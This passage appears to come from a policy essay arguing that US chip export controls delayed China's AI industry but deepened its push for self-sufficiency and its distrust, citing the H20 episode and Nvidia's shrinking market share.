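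American governments had not asked for such a limit. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. A country cannot satisfy that aim by changing its behaviour. The UN told Iraq which weapons it had to give up before the trade ban would end, but nobody has told China what it would have to do to buy the best chips freely.

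Loosening the controls has not restored China's trust either. Soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip again in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in May that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He wanted the controls lifted, so he had reason to stress the damage, and the ban on Nvidia's best products caused part of the fall. The regulators' response is stronger evidence of lost trust, because they discouraged purchases that would have helped Chinese AI companies immediately. They seem to have concluded that Washington might cut off the supply again.

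Denying chips to China appears to have delayed its AI industry but strengthened its resolve to become independent. The delay gives Washington some bargaining power while Chinese chips remain scarce and inferior, but less each year. To use that power, Washington would have to say what it wanted in return for chips, and Beijing would have to believe that the chips would keep coming.
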